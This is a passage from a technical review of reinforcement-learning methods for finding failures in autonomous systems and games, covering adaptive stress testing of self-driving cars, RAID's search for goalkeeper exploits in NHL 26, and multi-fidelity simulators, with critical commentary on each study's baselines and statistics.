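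Training starts near the end of the example. With the pedestrian already in the car's path and half a second to go, many continuations end in a collision, so the learner can learn from the 100,000-point difference. Episodes that end in a collision then differ only in M, which steers the learner towards less sensor noise and gentler movements. The start point then moves earlier, and the learner only has to work out the extra steps because it already knows the rest. This continues until it can cause the collision from the beginning. It doesn't have to copy the example, so it can find a more likely collision.

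Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a chain of N positions with two choices at each, where a wrong choice ends the episode. Learning from the beginning takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps, while learning backwards takes on the order of N². For N = 30, that is roughly a billion steps compared with 900.

The original version moves the start point when at least 20% of the episodes match the example's score. Koren and Kochenderfer instead train for a small fixed number of rounds at each point, which makes the total computation predictable. The default is ten rounds in AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm* module. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) later used the algorithm to carry failures from a fast simulator to a slow one. They count simulation steps rather than episodes, since many episodes start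 partway through.

### Which searches found a collision

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and a deep learner in three scenarios. This time, none of the methods had access to the simulator's state.

| Scenario | Pedestrian's start | Time steps | Distance term | Deep learner | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | on | found | found | found |
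| Medium | 6 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | off | not found | found | found |
| Hard | 6 m away | 100 of 0.05 s | off | not found | not found | found |

Each search ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulation steps, as it does in the toolbox, each search ran 50,000 steps, or about 1,000 full episodes in the medium scenario and 500 in the hard one. The backward algorithm then had 100 iterations with a batch size of 5,000, ten times as much simulation. So most of the simulation went toward improving failures that the search had already found. A tester who only wants to know whether the car can hit someone could stop after the search.

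In the easy scenario, the deep learner found the most likely collisions and Go-Explore the least likely. In the medium scenario, tree search found more likely collisions than Go-Explore. The backward algorithm improved the result every time. In the easy scenario, it brought tree search and the deep learner very close to the best possible reward, but Go-Explore still scored lower than the deep learner had without it. Go-Explore was therefore the weakest of the three wherever the others worked, so the argument for using it depends on the hard scenario.

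Sparse reward may explain why the deep learner failed in the medium scenario, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because both the reward and the pedestrian's start changed between the easy and medium scenarios. In the easy scenario, an average walk already leads to a collision, so the preference for ordinary behaviour steers the learner toward one, and it may not have needed the distance term. Running the medium scenario with the distance term on would have settled this.

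The hard scenario is physically the same as the medium one, but with twice as many decisions. The extra decisions matter because random accelerations partly cancel out, and they cancel more when they change more often (the transmission study had a similar effect with short pedal steps). With the tutorial's starting positions and accelerations of up to 1 m/s², uniform draws typically shift the pedestrian by 58 centimetres by the time the car arrives if they change every 0.1 seconds, but by only 41 centimetres if they change every 0.05 seconds. If a collision needs the pedestrian to be two metres further on than usual, which is the difference between the easy and medium starts, the probability per random episode falls from roughly 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1.5 million, ignoring any braking. This estimate is crude, and a smaller shift may be enough for a collision, but it makes it unsurprising that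 tree search, with its random rollouts, succeeded in the medium scenario and not in the hard one.

The study has no random-sampling baseline. One would have been useful because, in the medium scenario, a few thousand uniformly random episodes might have found a collision without any learning. The study also doesn't report how often each method succeeds over repeated searches.

### What the cells assume

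Go-Explore still needs someone to decide which situations count as different, and that decision can contain a lot of knowledge about the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues first defined a cell as a greyscale copy of the screen, shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels, and the average score was about 44,000. When they instead defined it by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, the average rose to about 666,000 with the same reward. The second definition includes the knowledge that keys and rooms matter, which is much the same knowledge a designer would put into a hand-made reward.

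Even the shrunken screen requires choosing an image size and a number of grey levels. If the cells are too coarse, different situations merge and progress goes undetected, and if they are too fine, every situation counts as new. Ecoffet and colleagues chose both settings for the first version by trying many combinations on the games themselves.

At the crosswalk, a cell combines the time step with the rounded disturbance at that step. This uses very little domain knowledge. It assumes that time matters and that similar disturbances at the same moment lead to similar situations, regardless of what came before. The second assumption is doubtful, because a pedestrian at the kerb and one in the middle of the road belong to the same cell if they accelerate equally at step 20, and the archive keeps only one of them.

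In practice, such merging may almost never happen. The released code rounds each of the six numbers to the nearest thousandth or so, which gives about 5 × 10²¹ possible cells per time step with the tutorial's ranges. A search of 50,000 steps will almost never reach the same cell twice. The archive is then just a list of every moment the search has visited, and it doesn't mark the moments when the pedestrian has got closer to the car.

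This is the case in the last row of the toy table, where progress is invisible until the end. If the search ignored the value estimates, a replayed random beginning followed by a random continuation would be just another random episode, with the same chance of a collision. So if the experiments used this rounding, something else must explain the success in the hard scenario. The published results don't show whether the value estimates helped, the restarts left more of the step budget for new disturbances, or Go-Explore was lucky.

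The toolbox can also build cells from the simulator's state, which includes the pedestrian's position. That would make progress much easier to recognise, but it would also build in the tester's knowledge that position matters, which is close to putting a distance term back in the reward. Later work on video games makes this trade-off openly. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* adds simple rules based on the navigation mesh, the game's own map of where characters can walk, and covers a world 1.5 kilometres square within ten hours on a single machine.

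## A hockey game's goalkeeper: an adversary that keeps finding the same exploit

In the ice hockey game NHL 26, a learning adversary finds a way to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper within hours, but when testers run it again, it usually finds a method they have already seen.

The game's publisher, Electronic Arts (EA), has people look for exploits, tricks that score too reliably (the term is unrelated to exploitation in a search). They have to look again after every change to the goalkeeper. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*.

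### One forward against one goalkeeper

The test targets the goalkeeper's software. The adversary controls a single forward who starts near the centre line, with no other players on the ice. It has the same controls as a human player: two control sticks, one for skating and one for moving the hockey stick, and five buttons that trigger feints. It can change its inputs only every five frames, and the program smooths the movements of the control sticks. These limits exclude tricks that need superhuman reactions, much as the probability model in adaptive stress testing discourages implausible flying.

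The adversary observes the positions and movements of the puck, net and goalkeeper, along with its own last eight actions. It gets a reward for each goal. To guide it before it can score, it also gets shaping rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game's own formula rates as good chances. Training stops when the adversary reaches a 90% scoring chance or goes 50,000 steps without improving. A run took 16 to 152 minutes on one PC.

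A goalkeeper is expected to concede sometimes, so a failure in this test is a strategy that scores too often, not a single goal. People judge afterwards which strategies qualify. Training the forward until it scores nearly every time therefore doesn't waste runs, because the testers want to know how reliably a strategy scores.

### Soft actor-critic

The adversary learns with soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. Like the learner in CRLFal, it has an actor, a critic and a store of past steps. But its actor is random, and the objective rewards it for staying random:

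expected sum over all steps of r + α·H(π(·|s))

H is the entropy of the policy π in state s, meaning the average of −ln π(a|s) over the actions a that it might choose. With two possible actions, H is 0 if the policy always picks the same one and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it picks each half the time. The temperature α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

When the actions are discrete, the best policy under this objective chooses each with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the expected return after that action, including later entropy. For example, feinting first might have a Q of 10 and shooting at once a Q of 9.

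| Temperature α | Feint first | Shoot at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |

At α = 1, the forward still shoots at once in about a quarter of cases, so the learner will correct its estimate for that option if it was too low. If shooting at once had a Q of only 5, the forward would do it less than 1% of the time. The learner keeps trying options that look nearly as good as the best one and mostly drops the rest. A good temperature depends on the size of the rewards, so *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) added a rule that sets it automatically. The rule raises α when the policy is less random than a chosen target and lowers it when the policy is more random.

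Storing past steps for reuse matters because games run slowly. A3C, one of the learners in the transmission study, needs fresh steps for nearly every update. Soft actor-critic can keep learning from old steps, because what the game did after an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports 120 steps per second for EA's football game on a standard development PC, compared with thousands in many research environments. At that rate, a million steps take 2.3 hours. By reusing experience, Haarnoja and colleagues taught a real four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 steps, or about 400 episodes.

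### Twenty runs, two strategies

As a baseline, Fuchs and colleagues trained the forward 20 times with different random seeds. Eleven runs ended with a backhand shot from the right side of the goal, and the other nine with a snapshot from the left.

The entropy term can't prevent this, because it rewards randomness in individual actions rather than variety in strategies. A forward that varies its skating slightly but always shoots from the same place can still have high entropy. The form of the policy can also narrow the search. For continuous actions such as stick positions, the actor usually outputs a bell curve, which has only one peak, so exploration stays close to the action that currently looks best (Islam and Huber, 2025, *Categorical Policies*). Haarnoja and colleagues use the mean action when they evaluate a trained policy, which removes even this randomness.

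Entropy can also steer the learner away from an exploit that needs precise timing. Suppose one position yields a reward of 10 only if the forward takes one exact action, while another yields 9 for any of eight actions. With α = 1, the second position gains up to ln 8 ≈ 2.1 in entropy, for a total of 11.1, so the learner chooses it. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) constructs a toy problem like this, where soft actor-critic learns the wrong action and a standard learner without the entropy term finds the right one.

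New seeds change the network's starting weights and the game's random events, but the network is trained to maximise the same reward in every run. Seeing no other ending in 20 runs implies, with 95% confidence, that the combined probability of all other endings is below 14% per run. A 95% chance of finding an exploit that turns up in 1% of runs would require 299 runs, or more than 12 days at an hour per run.

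An adversary also kept finding similar failures in a test of commercial self-driving truck software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) used soft actor-critic for adaptive stress testing in a scenario where another vehicle cut in front of the truck. The adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes. After 1,000 training episodes, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test episodes, but these collisions all followed a similar pattern. Warner and colleagues also trained a generative model on the error sequences that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. It caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were much more likely under the assumed error model. They were also more varied, which could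 well make them more useful to an engineer than the adversary's 284 similar ones.

The 1,000 training episodes also exclude the tuning. Warner and colleagues first tried 15 combinations of settings for 300 episodes each, or 4,500 in total. Two of the learning rates produced collisions in only 3% of episodes, compared with 96% for the default. But 3% of 300 episodes is nine collisions, so a tester who only wanted a first failure could have skipped the tuning.

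### Paying nothing for a known strategy

Fuchs and colleagues get variety by changing the reward between training runs. Their method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), works as follows:

1. Train a new forward with soft actor-critic until the stopping rule applies.
2. Let its best version play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average shot position and the most common type of shot.
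3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the forward scores in less than 10% of attempts.
4. Change the reward so that a shot of the same type within 2 metres of a listed position earns nothing. Return to step 1.

This is called reward masking. Once the best strategy earns no reward, training pushes the next forward toward a different one. The list stays fixed while a forward trains, so the reward doesn't shift during learning, as it can when several agents train at once and each is rewarded for differing from the others. Testers can also add known exploits, or intended ways of scoring, to the list before the first run.

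Finding strategies one at a time can rule out good combinations. Suppose the same type of shot works from three spots in a line, at 0, 1.5 and 3 metres, with success rates of 80%, 90% and 80%. The first forward finds the middle spot, and the 2-metre mask then covers the other two. A search for the best pair at least 2 metres apart would have found the two outer spots. With a radius of 1 metre, RAID could find all three. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*. If a sequential search requires only half the distance, its total reward is at least as high as that of the best set at the full distance. The proof assumes that each run finds the best strategy still allowed, which a deep learner can't guarantee.

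### What 30 iterations found

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice, once for 10 iterations, which took 14 hours, and once for 30 iterations, which took 48 hours. The first 10 iterations found the baseline's two strategies and eight others. RAID therefore found five times as many strategies as the baseline with half as many training runs.

The game's developers recognised six of RAID's strategies as exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated version of the game in which these exploits still worked. This is good evidence that RAID finds problems that matter to testers, but Fuchs and colleagues don't report how many known exploits it missed. RAID probably reduces the time people spend testing more than the total time testing takes, since it runs unattended and a person reviews the results at the end.

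Some forwards scored without shooting. This exposed a bug in the masking, because the first version of the program recorded a strategy only when a forward took a shot.

The returns fell quickly after the first ten iterations:

| Iterations | Strategies above the 10% cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 of 10 |
| 11–19 | 6 of 9 |
| 20–30 | 3 of 11 |

If all iterations took equally long, finding a new strategy took about 1.6 hours at first and almost six hours at the end. An iteration may be weak because the learner got stuck, even if there are still strategies to find. RAID therefore leaves weak strategies off the list, so that a later forward can try the same shot again.

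The mask can also fail to cover the shots it is meant to block. One forward learned to shoot from either of two positions, depending on where it started. The recorded average lay between them, and about a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle, so later forwards could still earn rewards for repeating those shots. If the two positions were more than 4 metres apart and equally common, the circle would cover neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before averaging.

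RAID is less useful for checking whether a fix worked, although it was built for repeated testing. Its two experiments tested the same goalkeeper and still found slightly different strategies, so an exploit that disappears after a fix may have been missed by chance. Running the old forward against the new goalkeeper isn't a reliable check either, because even a small change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can stop the forward from scoring, while a human could adapt and still score. Testers therefore have to try the old exploit themselves.

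### Paying extra for a different failure

Researchers in adaptive stress testing had noticed the same convergence years earlier. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, report that the method tends to find similar failures, and they add knowledge about driving to the reward to make the failures more varied. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, encourage variety by giving each failure a bonus proportional to its average distance from the failures already found. The program measures the distance between two failures by dividing their paths into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between matching segments. Their test has two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk, and the adversary is a tree search.

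Both versions of the search ran for the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two weaknesses in the driving software that the ordinary search missed. Most of the failures it found were still of the original type, because a repeated failure loses only part of its bonus, whereas a RAID mask removes the whole reward.

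Averaging the distances can also reward a new failure no more than a copy of a known one. If two known failures are 10 metres apart, an exact copy of either has an average distance of 5 metres from the pair, and so does a new failure halfway between them. Using the distance to the nearest known failure would fix this, which is in effect what RAID's mask does.

In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules for more than a chosen share of the time. This excludes cases where a pedestrian walks into a car that is behaving properly, but the adversary can still keep exploiting the same genuine mistake by the car.

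### Deciding what counts as the same

All of these methods need someone to define similarity. RAID's rule came from the game's developers, and a tester can widen the radius to 4 metres without knowing reinforcement learning. But the rule ignores everything before the shot. Two forwards reached almost the same spot from opposite sides, and RAID kept both only because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot. If both had used a backhand, the mask would have hidden the second approach.

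A general measure avoids writing a rule for each game, but it can reward the wrong differences. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, treat a run as too similar if an earlier policy would probably have chosen the same actions. In football, a player far from the ball can then make a run look new by moving at random. Fu and colleagues instead measure the distance between the game states that the policies reach. They trained four policies with each method and counted how many different passing routes to goal these used, averaged over three repetitions:

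| Football scenario | New seeds only | Different actions | Distant states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Counter-attack | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Corner kick | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

In two of the three scenarios, rewarding different actions did worse than training again with new seeds. The numbers are small, but a poor measure of similarity may be worse than none. Plain retraining also did fairly well with only four policies, so a tester should probably try a few new seeds before building anything more complicated.

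Masking can also leave the learner with little to learn from. In a simple navigation task, Zhou and colleagues found all four targets with masking alone. In a harder game, the mask kept rejecting most runs throughout training unless they added a reward for novelty on the rejected runs. RAID's circles are small, so early forwards can easily shoot outside them. Later forwards have less room as the circles fill the area in front of the goal, which may partly explain the weak later iterations.

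### Starting again each time

Each forward in RAID starts with untrained networks, so it has to learn to skate and handle the puck before it can find a new exploit. The steps that earlier forwards stored could help, because the mask changes only the rewards, which a program could recalculate.

Sestini and colleagues did something similar when training a football goalkeeper. After the main training, they trained new networks on a situation where the goalkeeper had done badly. Half of each training batch came from the old store of steps and half from new play. This took 200,000 steps, compared with 600,000 for the main training, and raised the success rate in the first such situation from 28% to 78%. Adding the new steps to the old store and sampling from the mixture worked less well.

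With the same saving, RAID's 30 iterations would take 16 hours instead of 48. The saving could be smaller in hockey, because much of the stored experience would come from strategies that the mask has made worthless.

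## Searching a cheap simulator before an expensive one

Besides reusing stored steps, a tester can save time by searching mostly in a simplified simulator and running the slower one only on disturbances that look dangerous in the first.

Sayom and Garcia built a simplified simulator for their drone. The drone should open its parachute whenever the battery is nearly empty, but a bug blocks the parachute outside a set range of altitudes. The simplified simulator models only the battery level, the altitude and two of the flight modes. It runs in under half a second, while a full simulation takes about 24 seconds. A tester who makes 1,000 simplified runs and then repeats 20 of them in full needs about 500 + 480 = 980 seconds, compared with 24,000 seconds for 1,000 full runs.

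The size of this gain depends on how many of the failures found in the cheap simulator also occur in the full one. Suppose 1,000 runs of the full simulator would produce 20 failures, or one per 1,200 seconds, and 1,000 runs of the cheap simulator also produce 20.

| Cheap failures that carry over | Time per confirmed failure | Gain over full runs only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 49 seconds | 24 times |
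| 10 of 20 | 98 seconds | 12 times |
| 2 of 20 | 490 seconds | 2.4 times |
| 1 of 20 | 980 seconds | 1.2 times |

The reduced model's speed hardly mattered for this bug. The search broke the requirement in 80 of 200 runs of the reduced model. If full runs failed as often, a tester would need 2.5 of them on average, which would take one minute, and building the reduced model surely took longer. Sayom and Garcia also knew about the bug when they decided which parts of the drone to keep, so their study is good evidence that a small model can reproduce a known failure but weaker evidence that it helps to find an unknown one.

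### A learner that chooses its simulator

*Safety Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) lets the learning algorithm choose when to use each simulator. The underlying method comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014), where it was developed to teach robots with few real-world trials.

The test problem is a 4 × 4 grid. The system under test walks towards a goal, and the adversary tries to block or collide with it. Each can move one cell or stay put. The expensive simulator contains puddles, in which a move succeeds only 20% of the time, and the cheap one leaves them out. The positions of the system and the adversary on 16 cells give 256 states, and with five actions per state there are 1,280 state-action pairs. That is few enough for the learner to keep a table of where each action has led and to calculate the best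 policy from it.

At the start the table is empty, so the learner assumes that every untried pair earns the highest possible reward. A failure earns 50 and the discount factor is 0.95. By Cutler and colleagues' formula, an untried pair is worth 50 / (1 − 0.95) = 1,000, as if it led to a failure at every step from then on, whereas an actual failure earns 50 once. The adversary therefore heads for untried pairs even if it already knows how to cause a failure. This is called optimism in the face of uncertainty, and it produces exploration without random actions.

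A pair counts as "known" after a fixed number of tries, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Beard and Baheri set the permitted error to ε = 0.25 and the permitted chance of a larger error to δ = 0.5. For a probability, the usual form of the inequality then requires

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 11.1, or 12 tries.

These settings are loose. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner would need 185 tries per pair instead of 12. Twelve tries can mislead it, because a move out of a puddle has a 0.8¹² chance, about 7%, of failing every time. The learner would then permanently treat that move as impossible, because it stops updating a pair once the pair is known.

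Two rules decide which simulator the learner uses:

- It moves up to the expensive simulator after ten known pairs in a row.
- It moves back down after five unknown pairs in a row, if the cheap simulator doesn't know the next pair either and the learner has added at least one known pair since moving up.

Information passes between the simulators in both directions. Suppose the adversary finds a shortcut in the dry grid that crosses a puddle in the wet one. It moves up to the wet grid, gets stuck, and after 12 tries has recorded in its table that the move rarely works. It keeps this result when it returns to the dry grid, so it looks for a way around the puddle there, where each step takes less computation.

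In the other direction, the learner uses the cheap simulator's estimates for pairs it does not yet know in the expensive one, provided that the two simulators' values differ by at most a tolerance β. Beard and Baheri set β to 1,250. Values in this grid can hardly differ by that much, so the learner probably always accepted the cheap simulator's estimate.

Cutler and colleagues give a small example of the benefit of passing information from an expensive simulator back to cheaper ones. A learner must find the best of five actions and needs 20 tries to know each one, so it needs 100 tries if it uses only the expensive simulator. Two cheaper simulators are available, but the two actions that look best in the more accurate of them are not the best in the expensive one. Passing information only from cheaper simulators to more expensive ones reduces the tries in the expensive simulator to 80, and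 passing it both ways reduces them to 60. On a real radio-controlled car, the two-way method needed 35% fewer real-world samples than the one-way method, averaged over three repetitions.

### Lowering the reward for a known route

Once every pair along a route to failure is known, the learner would keep following that route and repeat the same failure. To prevent this, Beard and Baheri lower the route's reward. The algorithm finds the step on the route with the largest gap in value between the best and second-best actions. It subtracts a fixed amount, R_inc, from the reward at that step and recalculates the policy.

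For example, the best action at that step might be worth 45 and the next best 20. If nothing else changes, a cut of 5 per repetition makes the two equal after five repetitions, while a cut of 0.25 takes 100. This may explain why small cuts made little difference in searches of up to 1,000 iterations, whereas R_inc = 5 produced up to 15% more failures. RAID's mask wastes fewer runs because it removes the whole reward at once.

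### How much the cheap grid saved

Beard and Baheri ran 25 trials with random starting positions for each setting. The only baseline was the same learner restricted to the expensive simulator. Early in the search, the two-simulator version found up to six times as many failures per sample. Later the difference disappeared, because once the learner has learned the expensive grid, it no longer returns to the cheap one.

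The early part of the search matters most to a tester with a small budget, so the sixfold gain is encouraging. However, the study has no random-sampling baseline, and on a grid this small a random adversary might intercept the system quite often. The table of pairs also becomes too large for more complex problems. At the crosswalk, the adversary set six continuous numbers at every step. With ten levels for each number, there would be a million actions per state, and the learner would need 12 million tries to learn a single state.

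### Carrying a crash from one simulator to another

In their 2021 study of the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues used a neural network instead of the table. A deep learner first finds a collision in a cheap simulator. The researchers then replay the disturbances that caused it in the expensive simulator and use the result as the example for the backward algorithm, which trains from the end of a known failure towards its beginning. The example doesn't have to end in a collision in the expensive simulator, because the learner can deviate from it.

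Training starts ten steps before the end and moves back four steps whenever a batch of episodes contains a failure. Koren and colleagues compared this with running the deep learner in the expensive simulator from the start. They either trained a new network for the second stage or continued with the one from the cheap simulator.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, new network | Expensive steps, reused network | Expensive steps, direct search |
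|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter on the car's noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| No simulation of the laser sensor | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

Searching the fast simulator first saves between just over half and 95% of the steps in the slow one. Whether it also saves time depends on how much longer a slow step takes than a fast one. In the third case, a new network uses 112,000 fast steps to save 26,200 slow ones, so it saves time only if a slow step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a fast one. The drone's two simulators differ in speed by a factor of almost 50, which would be enough. In the driving tests by Sorokin and colleagues, the slow simulator took only 1.8 times as long for emergency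 braking and four times as long for the lane change. With those simulators, the third case would have taken longer than searching the slow simulator alone.

Reusing the network saved the most steps here, but in several other cases Koren and colleagues tested, a reused network found no failure and a new one did. They suspect that the reused network had already narrowed its range of disturbances in the first simulator and therefore explored too little in the second. They recommend trying the reused network first and starting again with a new one if it finds no failure.

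Another test of the method used DriveSim, an industrial simulator from the chipmaker Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in the faster simulator, the method found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would have taken four and a half days. The car followed the simple braking rule from the earlier crosswalk studies, so this run was more a test of the search method than of real driving software.

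### Cheap failures that are not real

A failure in the cheap simulator is spurious if the expensive one does not reproduce it. Checking a single recorded run takes little computation, but if a failure almost carries over, the tester has to search around it and decide when to give up. Koren and colleagues limit the training at each starting point and reject the failure after five starting points in a row without one. They expect most rejections to take little computation because the first episodes start close to the end of the recorded run and are short, but their case studies don't measure this.

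The puddle grid can't test this either. A move through a puddle still succeeds 20% of the time, so every interception that is possible in the dry grid is also possible in the wet one, only less likely. Beard and Baheri include a final check that removes failures the expensive simulator rules out, but there should never have been any in this grid.

Realistic simulators disagree more seriously. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 driving scenarios in two simulators, one of which needs less compute than the other. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving program and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all the agreement was on harmless scenarios. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all cases.

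In their third scenario, a slower car cuts in ahead. Over six searches, the cheap simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that the expensive one confirmed. Searches that used only the expensive simulator found an average of 129 failures each in 320 tests. In the drone example, this would mean that none of the 20 candidates carries over.

### Real failures that the cheap simulator cannot show

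A spurious failure wastes some of the tester's expensive runs, whereas a hidden failure can leave the system looking safe. In the puddle grid, for example, the system under test can get stuck in a puddle, and with probability 0.8³, or 51%, it is still there after three attempts to leave. This gives a distant adversary time to reach it. In the dry grid, the system would have kept moving and might have reached its goal before the adversary arrived.

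Cutler and colleagues prove that their method does not try an action in the expensive simulator if a cheaper one has shown it to be clearly worse than the best. The proof assumes the cheap simulator never undervalues an action by more than β. This is reasonable for their car, since every manoeuvre works perfectly in the simplest simulator. For an adversary, it means the cheap simulator may show too many failures but not too few. Simplified simulators often leave out the sensor errors and skidding that cause failures, so this assumption can easily be wrong in falsification.

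Jiang (2018) shows that, in the worst case, a simulator saves no real-world samples if it is wrong about a single state-action pair and nobody knows which one. Suppose the simulated grid contains no failures and the real system fails after exactly one of the 1,280 pairs. Searching the entire simulated grid provides no information about which pair it is, so the tester has to try them in the real system as if the simulated grid did not exist. Most simulators are wrong in more than one place, but their errors usually follow a pattern that a learner can detect.

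Sorokin and colleagues built SimFusion to learn this pattern. It runs a test in the cheap simulator only if a trained classifier predicts with high confidence that both simulators would give the same result. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search using only the expensive simulator, with 31% fewer expensive runs.

Most of that gain doesn't seem to depend on the classifier. When Sorokin and colleagues picked the simulator for each test at random, SimFusion found only 22% more failures than this version for the lane change. By that figure, random picking would have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice the 16 from the expensive simulator alone. The cheap runs apparently help the search move towards dangerous scenarios even when they are chosen at random.

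SimFusion still misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the cheap simulator in the expensive one, and 20% failed in emergency braking and 16% in the lane change. A tester can use such a sample as a routine check. If 20% of the passes are wrong, rerunning 20 of them in the expensive simulator has a 99% chance of revealing at least one missed failure. For emergency braking, those 20 runs take about ten minutes.

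Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness, because starting from failures found in the low-fidelity simulator can make it harder to find failures that have no counterpart there. They consider this acceptable if the goal is to find a likely and instructive failure, but not if the goal is to estimate how often the system fails. A tester should therefore reserve some high-fidelity runs for disturbances that did not come from the low-fidelity search.

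### Predicting which failures will carry over

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use the cheap system to correct a prediction rather than to supply ready-made failures. The expensive system can be a physical robot, and the cheap one its simulation. Their method isn't reinforcement learning, but it addresses both errors.

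The method trains a model on the expensive tests done so far. To judge a new scenario, it takes n similar scenarios and compares the model's predicted risk with the risk that the cheap system measures. It also looks at the cheap results for k further scenarios in the same neighbourhood. The estimate is

average predicted risk + β × (average cheap risk of the k scenarios − average cheap risk of the n scenarios).

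Here β is a weight, not the tolerance from the grid method, and it grows with the correlation between the predictions and the cheap results. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 0.5 for the n scenarios. The cheap system gives an average of 0.4 for those scenarios and 0.6 for the k others, so the n scenarios were probably a little safer than the ones around them. With β = 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.6. If the cheap results are uncorrelated with the predictions, β is zero and they don't change the estimate.

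The correction reduces the variance of the estimate by at most the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 removes up to 25% of the variance, and one of 0.15 removes about 2%. So a cheap system that is only weakly correlated with the expensive one barely reduces the variance, however many times the tester runs it.

In each round, the method first explores by selecting scenarios that lie far from earlier tests or between groups of them. It then keeps the scenarios whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold and spreads the next batch of expensive tests across them.

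Parashar and colleagues compared this method with random sampling, with BAMS, which also combines cheap and expensive tests, and with methods that pick the worst predicted scenarios from different clusters. They report finding up to twice as many failures as the baselines, but the gains over BAMS in their tables are smaller. On recorded driving scenarios, 32% of the new method's tests were failures, compared with 27% for BAMS and 21% to 23% for random sampling. On a real four-legged robot, the failure rate was 60% for the new method and 50% for BAMS, from only 30 tests in each of two repetitions. The clearest gain on the robot was in severe failures, which made up 20% of the new method's tests and none of BAMS's.

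The cheap system did not always contribute to these gains. In the driving scenarios, its correlation with the predictions was about 0.15 in the dangerous regions. Leaving it out raised the share of failures from 32% to 35%, although the failures were a little less varied. It helped more in a car-detection test that paired real street images with synthetic copies, where the correlation was about 0.5. The table compares versions of the method on that test, with coverage measuring how far apart the failures are.

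| Version | Share of tests that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Without the cheap system | 14% | 0.79 |
| Without the exploration step | 30% | 0.60 |
| Exploration step only | 11% | 0.91 |

Using the system that takes less compute to run raised the number of failures found by about 70% at nearly the same coverage. With the exploration step, the search found fewer but more varied failures, so a tester who only wants a first failure might do better without that step.

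Even the faster simulator can be fairly slow. In a fourth test, with a robot arm that grasps a drinks can, one run of the faster simulator took about 83 seconds, more than three times as long as a full simulation of the drone. Parashar and colleagues had time for only 110 of these runs, compared with 2,000 for the four-legged robot, whose simulation took two seconds.

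## Predicting which tests will fail before simulating them

Even a fast simulator has to run every candidate test. If the system under test is itself a trained agent, a tester may be able to find likely failures faster with a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for the simulator. The surrogate is trained on the log of the agent's own training episodes, which include many failures, and it predicts which new tests are likely to fail. In the studies of trained agents below, the adversary sets the conditions at the start of an episode, such as the shape of a road or a robot's pose, and does not intervene after that.

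### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds of agent at DeepMind. One keeps a simulated humanoid standing, and fails if the humanoid falls. The other drives a racing car round a randomly generated track, and fails if the car hits a wall.

After training for about 300,000 episodes, the humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran another 300,000 random episodes would expect fewer than three falls, far too few to learn which poses are dangerous. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and their falls were already logged.

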